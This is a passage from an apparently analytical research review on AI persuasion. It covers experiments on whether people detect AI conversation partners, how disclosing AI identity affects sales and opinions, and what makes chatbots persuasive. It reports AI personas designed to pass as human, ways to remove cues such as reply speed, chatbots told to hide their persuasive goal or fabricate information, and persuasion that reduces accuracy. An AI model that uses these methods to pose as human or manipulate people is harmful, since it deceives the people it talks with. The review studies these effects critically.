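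Across five sets of articles, the five experts' majority vote misjudged only one of 300. Majority voting explains part of this success. If each expert misses 7% of AI articles and errs independently, at least three of the five will miss the same article only about 0.3% of the time. A customer reading a message has no such panel, and individual experts could fail badly when the model or its instructions changed. One expert found between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three sets, but only 17% of those written by a newer model, o1-pro, and none when that model was told to sound more human. This expert had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

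Experience helped a lot here, but Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between success and how often people used chatbots or how much they said they knew about them. One reason may be that editing a model's prose teaches people to recognise its recurring phrases, while asking a chatbot for recipes every day doesn't. The texts also differed, since the experts read articles of up to 1,000 words in a model's usual polished style, while Jones and Bergen's interrogators saw a few short messages from a persona designed to avoid that style.

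The Turing tests also measured individual ability poorly. With four verdicts per interrogator, a person who is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance of getting all four right, and someone who guesses has a 6% chance. Scores this noisy could hide a real benefit of experience. Judging sixty articles gives each reader a far more precise score, but nine readers are too few to show how common such skill is. An experiment in which experienced editors interrogate a persona for an hour would help settle whether their skill carries over to conversation.

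### Noticing without being asked

The interrogators' and readers' task is to look for an AI. People may not be on guard in everyday life, so Jones and Bergen argue that their results are a lower bound on how often people would be deceived there. That is reasonable if the AIs people meet are as well disguised as the ones in the tests. But a company's chatbot usually doesn't use slang or make spelling mistakes, and GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA in the three-party test.

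There is much less evidence on whether people notice a language model without being asked. Lewis and colleagues reported only that few of their participants seemed to realize they were bargaining with a program. After a covert experiment on Reddit, the researchers said that no user had raised the possibility that an AI wrote their comments. But people can suspect this without saying so, particularly if they are enjoying the argument or want to be paid.

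Asking people afterwards whether their partner was an AI suggests to them that it may have been, and they then reinterpret things they had ignored, such as a quick reply. If they have to choose between "human" and "AI", those who noticed nothing must guess.

Suppose 100 people negotiate a phone contract with an AI, and 10 of them notice. When a questionnaire asks what their partner was, 40% of the other 90 guess "AI". The study then reports that 46% suspected an AI, more than four times the share who noticed. Asking people who negotiated with a human reveals the problem, because 40% of them will also answer "AI". If people who noticed nothing guess at the same rate in both groups, the share who really noticed is

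(*s*ₐ − *s*ₕ) / (1 − *s*ₕ) = (0.46 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.10,

where *s*ₐ and *s*ₕ are the shares who answer "AI" after talking to an AI and to a human.

In the online debates of Salvi and colleagues (2025), people who had argued with an AI identified it about three-quarters of the time, but those who had argued with a person did no better than chance, mistaking their partner for an AI about half the time. Correcting for guessing with this 50% false-alarm rate lowers the share who recognised the AI from 75% to 50%, and d' is only about 0.7. Even that 50% includes people who first considered that their partner might be an AI when they read the question. Researchers can reduce this effect by starting with an open question, such as whether anything about the partner seemed strange, and mentioning AI only later.

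Asking people whether their partner is an AI can also affect the rest of an experiment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) didn't tell persuadees whether their partner was human or AI, and deliberately didn't ask them which they thought it was. Most persuadees took part in several conversations, and the question could have made them suspicious in later ones. The experiment therefore didn't measure how many of them believed they were talking to a person.

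Whether participants can tell that they are talking to a language model matters most when an experiment's conclusion depends on their believing it is human. In one experiment in *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation* (Bahmani, 2026), participants bargained with an AI that they believed was human. Some were told that this supposed human had used AI to train or get advice. Mentioning AI could have made them suspect that there was no human at all, so the groups might have differed in suspicion as well as in the intended way. Comparing the rate of suspicion in each group would help rule this out.

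### Which cues a company can remove

Reply speed is the easiest cue to remove. In Hackenburg's experiments, expert human debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words. The AI sent an average of 294 words in less than a second, so an attentive person had good reason to suspect a machine. Jones and Bergen avoided this problem by delaying each AI message according to its length and the length of the message before it.

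Length is harder to control, because models only loosely follow instructions about it. For one version of their AI, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore adjusted the requested length each day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of conversations already completed, the new target is

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, if the goal is 51 words and the first 40% of conversations averaged 61, the target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 61) / 0.6, or about 44 words. The slower, briefer AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per reply. Persuadees rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a scale of 0 to 100, a modest increase for a large change in speed and length. They may have paid more attention to what their partner wrote than to how fast it replied, though rating a partner as human-like is different from believing it is human.

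Style may strongly affect whether people mistake a language model for a human. Jones and Bergen delayed the messages of all their AIs, and telling GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona still raised the share of conversations in which people judged it to be human from 36% to 73%. Bergen says in a UC San Diego article that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out how to do so. A company or anyone else using the model can explain how in a few paragraphs of instructions.

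But these personas would suit few businesses. A bank's adviser or a supplier's sales manager can't easily misspell words, claim not to know the terms of the contract, or treat the conversation as a joke. The experiments don't show whether a model can pass as a competent professional, whose correct and courteous prose would look more like an AI's. Customers might also suspect human staff of being AIs if they write that way or paste in standard replies, so a company that wants its employees to seem human may have to remove some of the same cues from their messages.

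## What changes when people are told the other side is an AI

A company may tell people they are dealing with an AI by choice or because the law requires it. In one experiment with sales calls, this disclosure cut purchases by about 80%, but in several persuasion experiments it made almost no difference.

### Separating the label from the behaviour

When a shop replaces a salesperson with an AI and tells its customers, the conversation changes and so does what customers believe about the seller. If sales fall, either change could be the cause. Researchers can separate the two by crossing the seller's real identity with the stated one. Suppose 4,000 customers receive a sales call, 1,000 in each of four groups, and buy at these invented rates:

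| | Stated identity: human | Stated identity: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real identity: human | 20% | 14% |
| Real identity: AI | 24% | 15% |

Each comparison between two cells answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it measures | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Along the top row | Effect of the AI label on a human seller | 14 − 20 = −6 |
| Along the bottom row | Effect of the AI label on an AI seller | 15 − 24 = −9 |
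| Down the left column | Effect of the AI's behaviour when customers think it is human | 24 − 20 = +4 |
| Down the right column | Effect of the AI's behaviour when customers think it is an AI | 15 − 14 = +1 |
| Top left to bottom right | Both effects together | 15 − 20 = −5 |

A company that openly replaces its staff with an AI can compare only sales by humans whom buyers know to be human with sales by an AI that buyers know to be an AI. Its managers might conclude that the AI is a poor seller, even though it outsells the human when buyers are told that both are human or that both are AI.

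Few experiments fill all four cells, because two of them require researchers to mislead participants. In the Osaka bargaining game, Fu and colleagues told everyone the truth, so the label and the opponent's behaviour changed together. Godazgar and colleagues filled the top row, since humans made every decision and only the label varied. Hackenburg and colleagues varied who did the persuading but gave no label. Vaccaro and Curhan list as an open question whether people respond to warmth and dominance from an AI as they would from another human. Testing this would require filling the bottom row of the table for both a warm and a dominant version of the same AI.

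In a live conversation, the label can also change how the exchange goes. A customer who hears that the caller is an AI may give shorter answers, which leaves the AI less to respond to. The difference in the bottom row includes these effects. Researchers can avoid them by showing everyone the same written message, but this removes the live conversation.

### Sales calls before and after disclosure

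The 80% figure comes from a Chinese financial company that phoned its customers to offer loan renewals. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured call from a proficient worker, an inexperienced worker or a voice chatbot. Some customers never learned that the caller was a chatbot. Others found out at the start, after the conversation or after buying, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher.

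When customers were not told they were dealing with a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start reduced the purchase rate by 79.7%, to about 80% of the inexperienced workers' rate (4 × 0.203 ≈ 0.8).

The timing of disclosure helps to explain this. Disclosure after the conversation can still affect a purchase if the customer hasn't yet decided. The trade magazine Document Media reports no negative consequences when customers found out after the conversation. If so, customers who were told earlier didn't refuse simply because they objected to buying from a machine. Early disclosure seems to have damaged the conversation. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, their calls were shorter, and they thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Late disclosure preserves the sale only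 because customers don't know they are talking to a chatbot while it is persuading them, which defeats much of the purpose of telling them.

Luo and colleagues ran the experiment before language models could hold a general conversation, and customers who heard the word "chatbot" then may have expected something like a telephone menu. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less negatively, so the negative reaction may have weakened as more people have used AI.

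A later experiment found a much smaller effect. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) studied a voice chatbot's calls to 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. Disclosing at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech made them 5.6% more likely to respond and raised their intention to accept an order by 10.1%. Results also improved when the chatbot both used these features and disclosed its identity.

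This isn't a close replication, because responding to a dispatcher is a smaller step than renewing a loan, and the drivers were offered work. The study appeared in 2026, but the manuscript dates from 2022, so its chatbot is also older than current language models. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) tests a newer AI sales agent on live customers, but still cites the 2019 experiment as evidence that disclosure reduces sales. We therefore know little about how much disclosure would reduce a current language model's sales on the same kind of call.

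A policy brief, *When sales agents aren’t human* (2025), attributes the penalty to a general preference for humans over machines. It advises companies to disclose the AI before the conversation and offset the penalty with emojis, humour and personalisation. This resembles what worked with the truck drivers, although the brief's evidence is about trust and intentions to buy, which don't always lead to purchases.

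### Bad offers, good offers and expected trust

Disclosure can also help a company when its offer is disappointing. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek used concert tickets and ride fares to study how people react to offers that are worse or better than expected. In one scenario, a ride to a restaurant costs 15 dollars and the ride back costs several times as much. Garvey told WSFL-TV that people tolerated a bad deal better when it came from a chatbot, but were more grateful for a good deal when it came from a human.

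Garvey's explanation is that people try to work out why someone is making them an offer. They may see a high price from a person as greed and a low one as kindness, but they don't attribute such intentions to an AI. A company could exploit this by having an AI announce price rises and a person announce discounts. He warns customers that somebody set up the algorithm and is responsible for the offer.

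If he is right, an experiment that mixes good and bad offers could find no average effect of the AI label even though the label changes how people respond to both. But people aren't always more tolerant of bad offers from an AI. Some ultimatum game players rejected unfair offers from an AI more often than from a human.

The label can matter in repeated interactions too. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Participants played with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was, so the experiment covered all four combinations of actual and stated partner. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing a bot. *Selling in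 the Wild* describes this as a trade-off between transparency and efficiency. The bots chose moves rather than words, so the result shows how people react to machines in general, not to the way a language model talks.

People may also distrust an AI negotiator before it has done anything. In a study by Sondern and colleagues (2025), which Fu and colleagues describe, participants read about an employment negotiation with either an AI or a human. They expected less trust and a less positive experience with the AI, and giving it an avatar didn't remove the difference. Nobody negotiated, so the study measured only expectations, which a fair offer or a pleasant conversation might have changed. These expectations still matter if they lead a job applicant to withdraw or to prepare for a hostile negotiation.

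### A human opponent with AI help

Sometimes people learn only that their human opponent has used AI, for example to prepare. Bahmani tested the effect of this knowledge in a doctoral thesis at York University in Toronto by telling only some participants about their opponent's AI use. He reasoned that people might think their opponent was better prepared and change their own behaviour, whether or not the AI had given any real advantage.

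In the first experiment, people negotiated with each other in a laboratory. The second was online, with more participants and with AI opponents posing as people. AI opponents behave more uniformly than human ones, though an AI that answers freely can still respond differently to a more cautious participant.

Knowing that the opponent used AI had no overall effect on results. Women tended to do worse when they knew, while men's results stayed about the same. Bahmani calls the support for a gender difference partial and the results mixed. He had predicted that the information would make women worry about confirming a stereotype and make men feel that their masculinity was under threat, but the data supported neither explanation. The gender difference therefore needs further testing before it can be considered established. The lack of an overall effect is also weak evidence about how people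 negotiate when they know the other side is an AI, because these participants still thought a person was making the decisions.

### The same argument under different labels

In persuasion experiments, the label has usually mattered much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. A third of participants read that an expert AI model had written it, a third read that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label.

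Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale of 0 to 100. There was no control group, so the message may not account for all of this rise, but that doesn't affect the comparison between labels. The AI label produced 0.11 points more support than no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). The data rule out a large penalty for the AI label, but not one of 2 or 3 points, which would be a substantial part of a 10-point effect.

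Most participants believed the label they saw (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human label). Excluding those who did not widened the gap between the two labels to 1.82 points, which was still not significant. However, this removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Among older participants, the AI label reduced support by about 3 points compared with the human label.

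Comparing the AI label with the human label shows whether people listen more to a human expert than to an AI. Gallegos and colleagues consider the unlabelled group the better baseline for judging a law that requires labels only on AI texts, because human texts would remain unlabelled under such a law. In that group, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

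The result also holds in conversation. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model that argued against it. They presented the model as either an AI tool or a human expert, and varied whether it had a humanlike tone. Participants became less confident in their beliefs, with no significant differences between the versions. The model's facts and evidence apparently persuaded people without relying on any special trust in machines.

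Other studies found that people think less of arguments labeled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments significantly less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI, especially compared with a human expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages less if they thought an AI, rather than health authorities, had produced them. But in a third experiment, people who learned that an AI had written some advice were just as willing to use it, even though they rated the source as less competent. Gallegos and colleagues similarly warn that ratings of political messages don't necessarily show how much the messages change opinions.

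### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

A label may have no effect because people already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with the language model GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card before the chat and a banner during it with the label "AI-generated". For a third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal.

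| Disclosure | Participants | Rise in support (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 497 | 6.3 |

Labeling the other side as an AI made practically no difference to persuasion. After adjustment for the policy issue, the estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. But 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked with an AI, including those who saw no label. The experiment therefore shows that a label doesn't weaken persuasion when people already know they are talking with an AI, but it can't show what happens when people who thought the other side was human learn the truth.

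Revealing the instructions cut the effect roughly in half. Participants in this group argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They also stayed slightly longer, so the smaller effect wasn't due to people leaving early. The card revealed several things at once, so some may have resisted because they knew the chatbot's goal and others because they knew it was supposed to hide that goal.

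The second possibility might explain why *Just the Facts* (2026) reached a different conclusion. In that experiment, conversations with an AI still substantially reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants knew it was trying to persuade them. Larger reductions were associated with factual argument rather than with rapport or storytelling, and evidence may remain convincing even when people know it is meant to persuade them. Disclosure may also have weakened the effect by too little for the experiment to detect, since its 1,297 participants were divided among eight versions of the conversation, or about 160 each if the groups were equal.

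### Why the label matters more in some settings

| Experiment | Setting | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Phone calls selling loan renewals | Purchase rate 79.7% lower |
| Xu and colleagues | Phone calls offering freight orders | Response probability about 11% lower |
| Godazgar and colleagues | Group bargaining for money | Earnings about 18% lower |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Written policy message | No significant difference |
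| Boissin and colleagues | Text conversation about beliefs | No significant difference |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Text conversation about policy | Practically no difference |

The clearest pattern is that an AI label matters more when people decide about money or work than when they report an opinion. This is plausible because a reader can judge an argument about student-athletes by its content, while a borrower relies on the seller to describe the loan correctly and deal with any later problems. Bargaining also raises the question of who deserves the money, which reading a policy argument does not.

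In at least one study, an exception to this pattern, disclosure alone had no detectable effect on how often participants trusted their partner. Schanke, Burtch and Ray, in *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, used a game in which a participant could refuse to play or trust a partner to roll a die, with a five-in-six chance that both would gain. The partner could instead keep the money and leave the participant with nothing. The partner was always an automated agent, and in some groups it first sent a text or voice message. Trust was highest when the agent was openly automated and spoke in a copy of the participant's own voice. Schanke and colleagues suggest that people in the other groups may have suspected a machine anyway.

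This result also weakens the idea that voice makes disclosure harmful. The two experiments with phone calls found a penalty for disclosure, but Schanke's experiment with voice messages didn't, and Godazgar's found one without any phone call. However, one recorded message is a weak test of what would happen in a sales call.

The age of the systems can't fully explain the pattern either. Better software can't remove a penalty that comes from the AI label alone. Greater familiarity with AI may well have reduced the penalty since 2019, but Godazgar and colleagues published their result in 2026.

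Another difference is that customers can hang up on a sales call, whereas participants in a persuasion experiment have agreed to take part and usually want to finish. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of chat, and acknowledge that people might ignore a real campaign or leave sooner. Luo and colleagues found that hang-ups didn't account for their result, but customers who stay on the line can still stop listening. To separate these explanations, researchers could have one current language model sell the same product by phone and by text, randomise disclosure, let customers leave at any time, and measure both their opinion of the product and whether they buy it.

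## Experiments on how far a conversation with an AI shifts opinions

The experiments in this section compare people who hear an AI argue for a position with people who don't hear that argument. They can show that an AI changes opinions, but not that it does so better than a person would. Most of the evidence comes from three projects published in *Science* and *Nature* in 2024 and 2025, on conspiracy theories, political candidates and policy.

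### Conspiracy beliefs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether conspiracy beliefs had seemed resistant to evidence because the evidence in earlier attempts was too weak or too general. Influential theories instead attribute this resistance to the psychological needs that the beliefs meet. In the treatment group, each participant named a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it over three rounds of conversation with evidence tailored to that person. The control group discussed an unrelated topic.

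Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 20%, even among people with entrenched beliefs, and the effect was still there two months later. The reduction is relative, so someone who rated their belief at 80 out of 100 would drop to 64 and still be more convinced than not. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, points out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory afterwards.

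In September 2026, Costello and colleagues published corrected data. According to a statement that Phelan summarised for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the original analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described them, and a coding error had added spliced rows to the public dataset. The association's journal, *Science*, had already issued an expression of concern, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Screening errors can be serious because dropping the wrong people may make the two groups no longer comparable. But the corrected analysis, with 2,044 people in two experiments, still gives a reduction of about 20%. Costello and colleagues did the reanalysis themselves and posted the data and code so that others can check it.

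The evidence that the effect lasts comes from fewer people than the total number of participants. Only the first experiment, with 748 people in the corrected sample, had follow-ups. These took place after ten days and two months, and some people always fail to return for them.

Participants may also have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. An active control doesn't solve this problem, because only the people who heard the AI argue against their theory know which answer would please. Belief in other conspiracy theories, which the AI hadn't discussed, fell as well. People may have become more sceptical in general, or they may have worked out what the study was about. The two-month result makes politeness a less likely explanation, since the wish to please should fade, but someone who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it.

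### Presidential candidates

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models argue for political candidates in conversations with people. The Berkman Klein Center's *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) quotes their conclusion that such conversations can change attitudes and voting intentions in three countries with different electoral systems. In each country, people moved towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

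In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. A shift of that size would change votes mainly among people who were nearly undecided, because a Trump supporter whose preference for Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. Bailey and Torres also describe the changes in this line of research as durable, which matters because a campaign needs the effect to last until polling day.

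The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would occur in a real campaign, according to a press release on Nature Asia (2025). They could be larger, because people who know a chatbot's goal may resist it, as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. But few voters would give a chatbot six minutes of attention without being paid, which could make the effects smaller.

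### Policy opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest project, three experiments on policy opinions with 76,977 adults in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Most participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that argued for it, and rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 positions, balanced between left and right. People could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fixed payment, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges, which took nine minutes.

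The British participants' attitudes shifted by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among those who had disagreed with the position at the start. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters, who also disagreed with it at the start, by only 3.9 points. A plausible reason is that voters had been thinking about Trump for years, whereas many of the British participants may have formed their opinion on a policy while filling in the questionnaire. The two projects also differed in country, length of conversation and question, so comparing them doesn't show how much prior thought matters. Weak opinions can't fully explain AI persuasion, because Costello and colleagues found that AI also persuaded entrenched believers.

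A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. An immediate effect of 9 points, for example, would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points. Some people may have overstated their agreement at first out of politeness, and some may have forgotten the arguments or heard someone else refute them.

A conversation was also more persuasive than a written text. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 3.6 points more. But PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment by other researchers in which a simple argument appeared to work as well as a tailored debate with an AI. Sample size may explain some of the disagreement. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 760 people in each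 group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.6 points. It needs fewer people if the analysis takes each person's first rating into account.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

The British experiments were designed to find out why some AIs persuade more than others. The table shows the attitude shift without each change that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, and how much the change added.

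| Change | Attitude shift without it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, with open-source models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| The same, with commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Information about the persuadee | 8.5 | 0.43 |

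Larger models were more persuasive, but each further gain requires a much larger model. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the amounts of computing power used to train two models, the estimated gain from moving to the larger one is

1.59 × log₁₀(*C*₂ / *C*₁).

Ten times the computing power makes a model 1.59 points more persuasive, and a hundred times adds 3.2 points. The newer of the two versions of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, though they are thought to be the same size and to differ only in the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a developer would need about 160 times the computing power to get the same gain from size alone.

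The formula is most reliable for the open-source models, which Hackenburg and colleagues all gave the same later training. A tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points for these models. The estimate for commercial models is 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so computing power could matter a good deal or not at all. Developers train the commercial models in different and mostly undisclosed ways, and the figures for their computing power are outside estimates.

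Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade, using two methods. First, they retrained open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added an insignificant 0.26 points. Second, they trained a reward model, a separate AI that scores possible replies, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the persuadee. Before each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the persuadee saw only the one with the highest score.

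The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. This matters because people can run some models of this size on a laptop, outside the control of any AI company. The method did much less for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

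### Facts, stories and personal details

In each conversation, the model received one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The basic version told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others had it tell stories, mention that similar people agreed, or provide a lot of facts and evidence. For "deep canvassing", the model drew out the participant's views before arguing. For "moral reframing", it presented the position in terms of the participant's own values.

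Telling the model to give facts worked best, shifting attitudes by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instructions. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, which researchers had developed for human persuaders, did significantly worse than the basic instructions. These techniques may use up a short conversation on questions and rapport, or they may depend on a listener who seems to care.

Giving models personal information in advance made little difference. Some models received the participant's first rating and their reasons for it, and others also received details such as age, education and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. But models without this information could still respond to what participants wrote, so the result doesn't show that an AI could persuade people as well while ignoring their objections. Tailoring could therefore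 still have been important in the conspiracy experiments, where GPT-4 Turbo answered each person's own reasons.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information is the main reason some versions persuaded more than others. They counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation and estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of attitude shift. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

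That doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The instructions were assigned at random, but they could have changed the tone or structure of the replies as well as the number of claims. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the instructions was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99, which covers almost any positive relationship. Hackenburg and colleagues found better evidence in later experiments, where an AI became much less persuasive when they limited it to the speed and message length of human debaters.

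### More persuasion, less accuracy

An AI that makes more claims can also get more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Several other changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

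| Change | Attitude shift | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 points |
| Reward model, open-source models | +2.32 | −2.22 points |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Instructions to fabricate information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 points |

In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, opinions shifted by 15.9 points. The AI made an average of 22.1 claims in each of these conversations, of which 29.7%, or roughly 6.6, were inaccurate. In the average conversation, it made 5.6 claims, of which 16.0%, or about 0.9, were inaccurate.

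David Rand, who worked on both this project and the one with voters, told Science News that lies were not more compelling than truth. Models may run out of good facts when they have to produce many. To test whether lying helps, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. However, the instruction lowered its share of accurate claims by only 2.5 points, too small a change to reveal much about the effect of lying. Across the experiments, they also found no sign that false claims persuaded better after accounting for the total number of claims.

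The accuracy figures are rough. When GPT-4.5 was told to use facts, 56% of its claims were rated accurate in the second experiment and 72% in the third. Two professional fact-checkers largely agreed with the AI fact-checker on a sample of 198 messages (correlation 0.84), but all the messages came from the older GPT-4o, not from the models that made the most errors. Comparisons within an experiment are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

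### When opinions move during a conversation

These experiments measured opinions only before and after the conversation, so they can't show whether people changed their minds gradually or all at once. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for a new rating after every message. The persuader, GPT-5, always argued against the person's initial view.

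The main comparison covers 171 people in the United States. Of these, 32 discussed general claims by text, such as whether social media make people stupid, and 24 discussed such claims aloud. The claims came from the online debates of Salvi and colleagues. Another 106 people discussed a decision in their own lives by text, such as whether to leave a job. All three groups moved significantly further towards the AI's side than a control group that discussed topics such as whether dogs are better than cats.

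The three groups add up to 162 people, which leaves only nine for the control group. A good control group matters especially here because the AI always took the opposite side. Someone who gives an unusually high rating by chance will tend to give a lower one next time, even without hearing an argument, and this looks like persuasion. Nine people are too few to measure that drift precisely. The experiment also doesn't show whether speech persuades more or less than text, and participants in the voice group could read a transcript as they talked.

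The step-by-step ratings are more informative. Moore and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed. One group of 44 people ended up an average of only 4 points closer to the AI's position. The other 40 people moved 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back. The average for everyone is about 23 points, which describes neither group. If other experiments have a similar pattern, an average attitude shift of 9 points could mean that a minority changed their minds substantially and most people hardly at all.

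This kind of algorithm divides people into as many groups as researchers ask for, so finding two groups doesn't prove there are two kinds of people. Asking for a rating after every message might also change the answers, because people may feel they should react each time or stay consistent with what they just said.

Moore and colleagues also rated GPT-5's messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Opinions shifted less when the messages appealed more to authority, both among the 32 people who typed about general claims and in 750 of Salvi's debates. Logical appeals had no clear association with persuasion in either group. These results don't necessarily contradict the British experiments, where facts were persuasive, because nobody randomly varied the style of appeal here, and GPT-5 may have relied more on authority with people who were already resisting.

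### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In all of these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade. People more often ask a chatbot for information or advice, but its answer may still favour one side. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in such answers. They used 40 Reddit questions on politics, marketing, mental health and general explanations to open 6,000 simulated conversations, with language models writing both sides. The five models that played the assistant included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For comparison, some conversations used explicit instructions to persuade.

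Without such instructions, 7,654 of the 7,657 model replies that Poungpeth and colleagues analysed contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same questions. The models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies, compared with 22.6% for people, who relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. In conversations about mental health, the models most often used encouragement.

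These figures depend on a very broad definition of persuasion. If giving a reason or encouraging someone counts, almost any helpful answer is persuasive, and a long answer is likely to contain more techniques than a short comment. No people took part in the conversations, so the audit can't show that anyone changed their mind. It does show that models give reasons and evidence by default, the approach that worked best in the British experiments. To measure the effect on opinions, researchers could have people ask a chatbot an ordinary question, randomly vary which side its answer favours, and compare their opinions afterwards with those of people who asked about something else.

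### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion may not lead to a change in behaviour. Costello and colleagues found changes in what people said they intended to do about conspiracy theories, and Lin and colleagues found changes in voting intentions, but stating an intention takes no effort. There is some evidence of real actions. In the later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people donated their own money to a charity after talking with an AI, and the researchers cite other work in which AI conversations led people to sign petitions. But signing a petition or making a small donation takes a minute, and people can do it before the effect of the conversation fades, while voting may come weeks later.

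Hackenburg and colleagues see attention as the greatest practical obstacle. Their most persuasive conversations were long and full of information, and it is unclear whether people would choose to have them outside a paid survey. If a campaign offered such a conversation to 1,000 voters, and the 50 who finished it shifted by 9.4 points while the rest did not shift at all, the average shift would be about 0.5 points. If 40% of that remained a month later, the average shift would be about 0.2 points.

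## AI against ordinary human persuaders, and the pooled evidence

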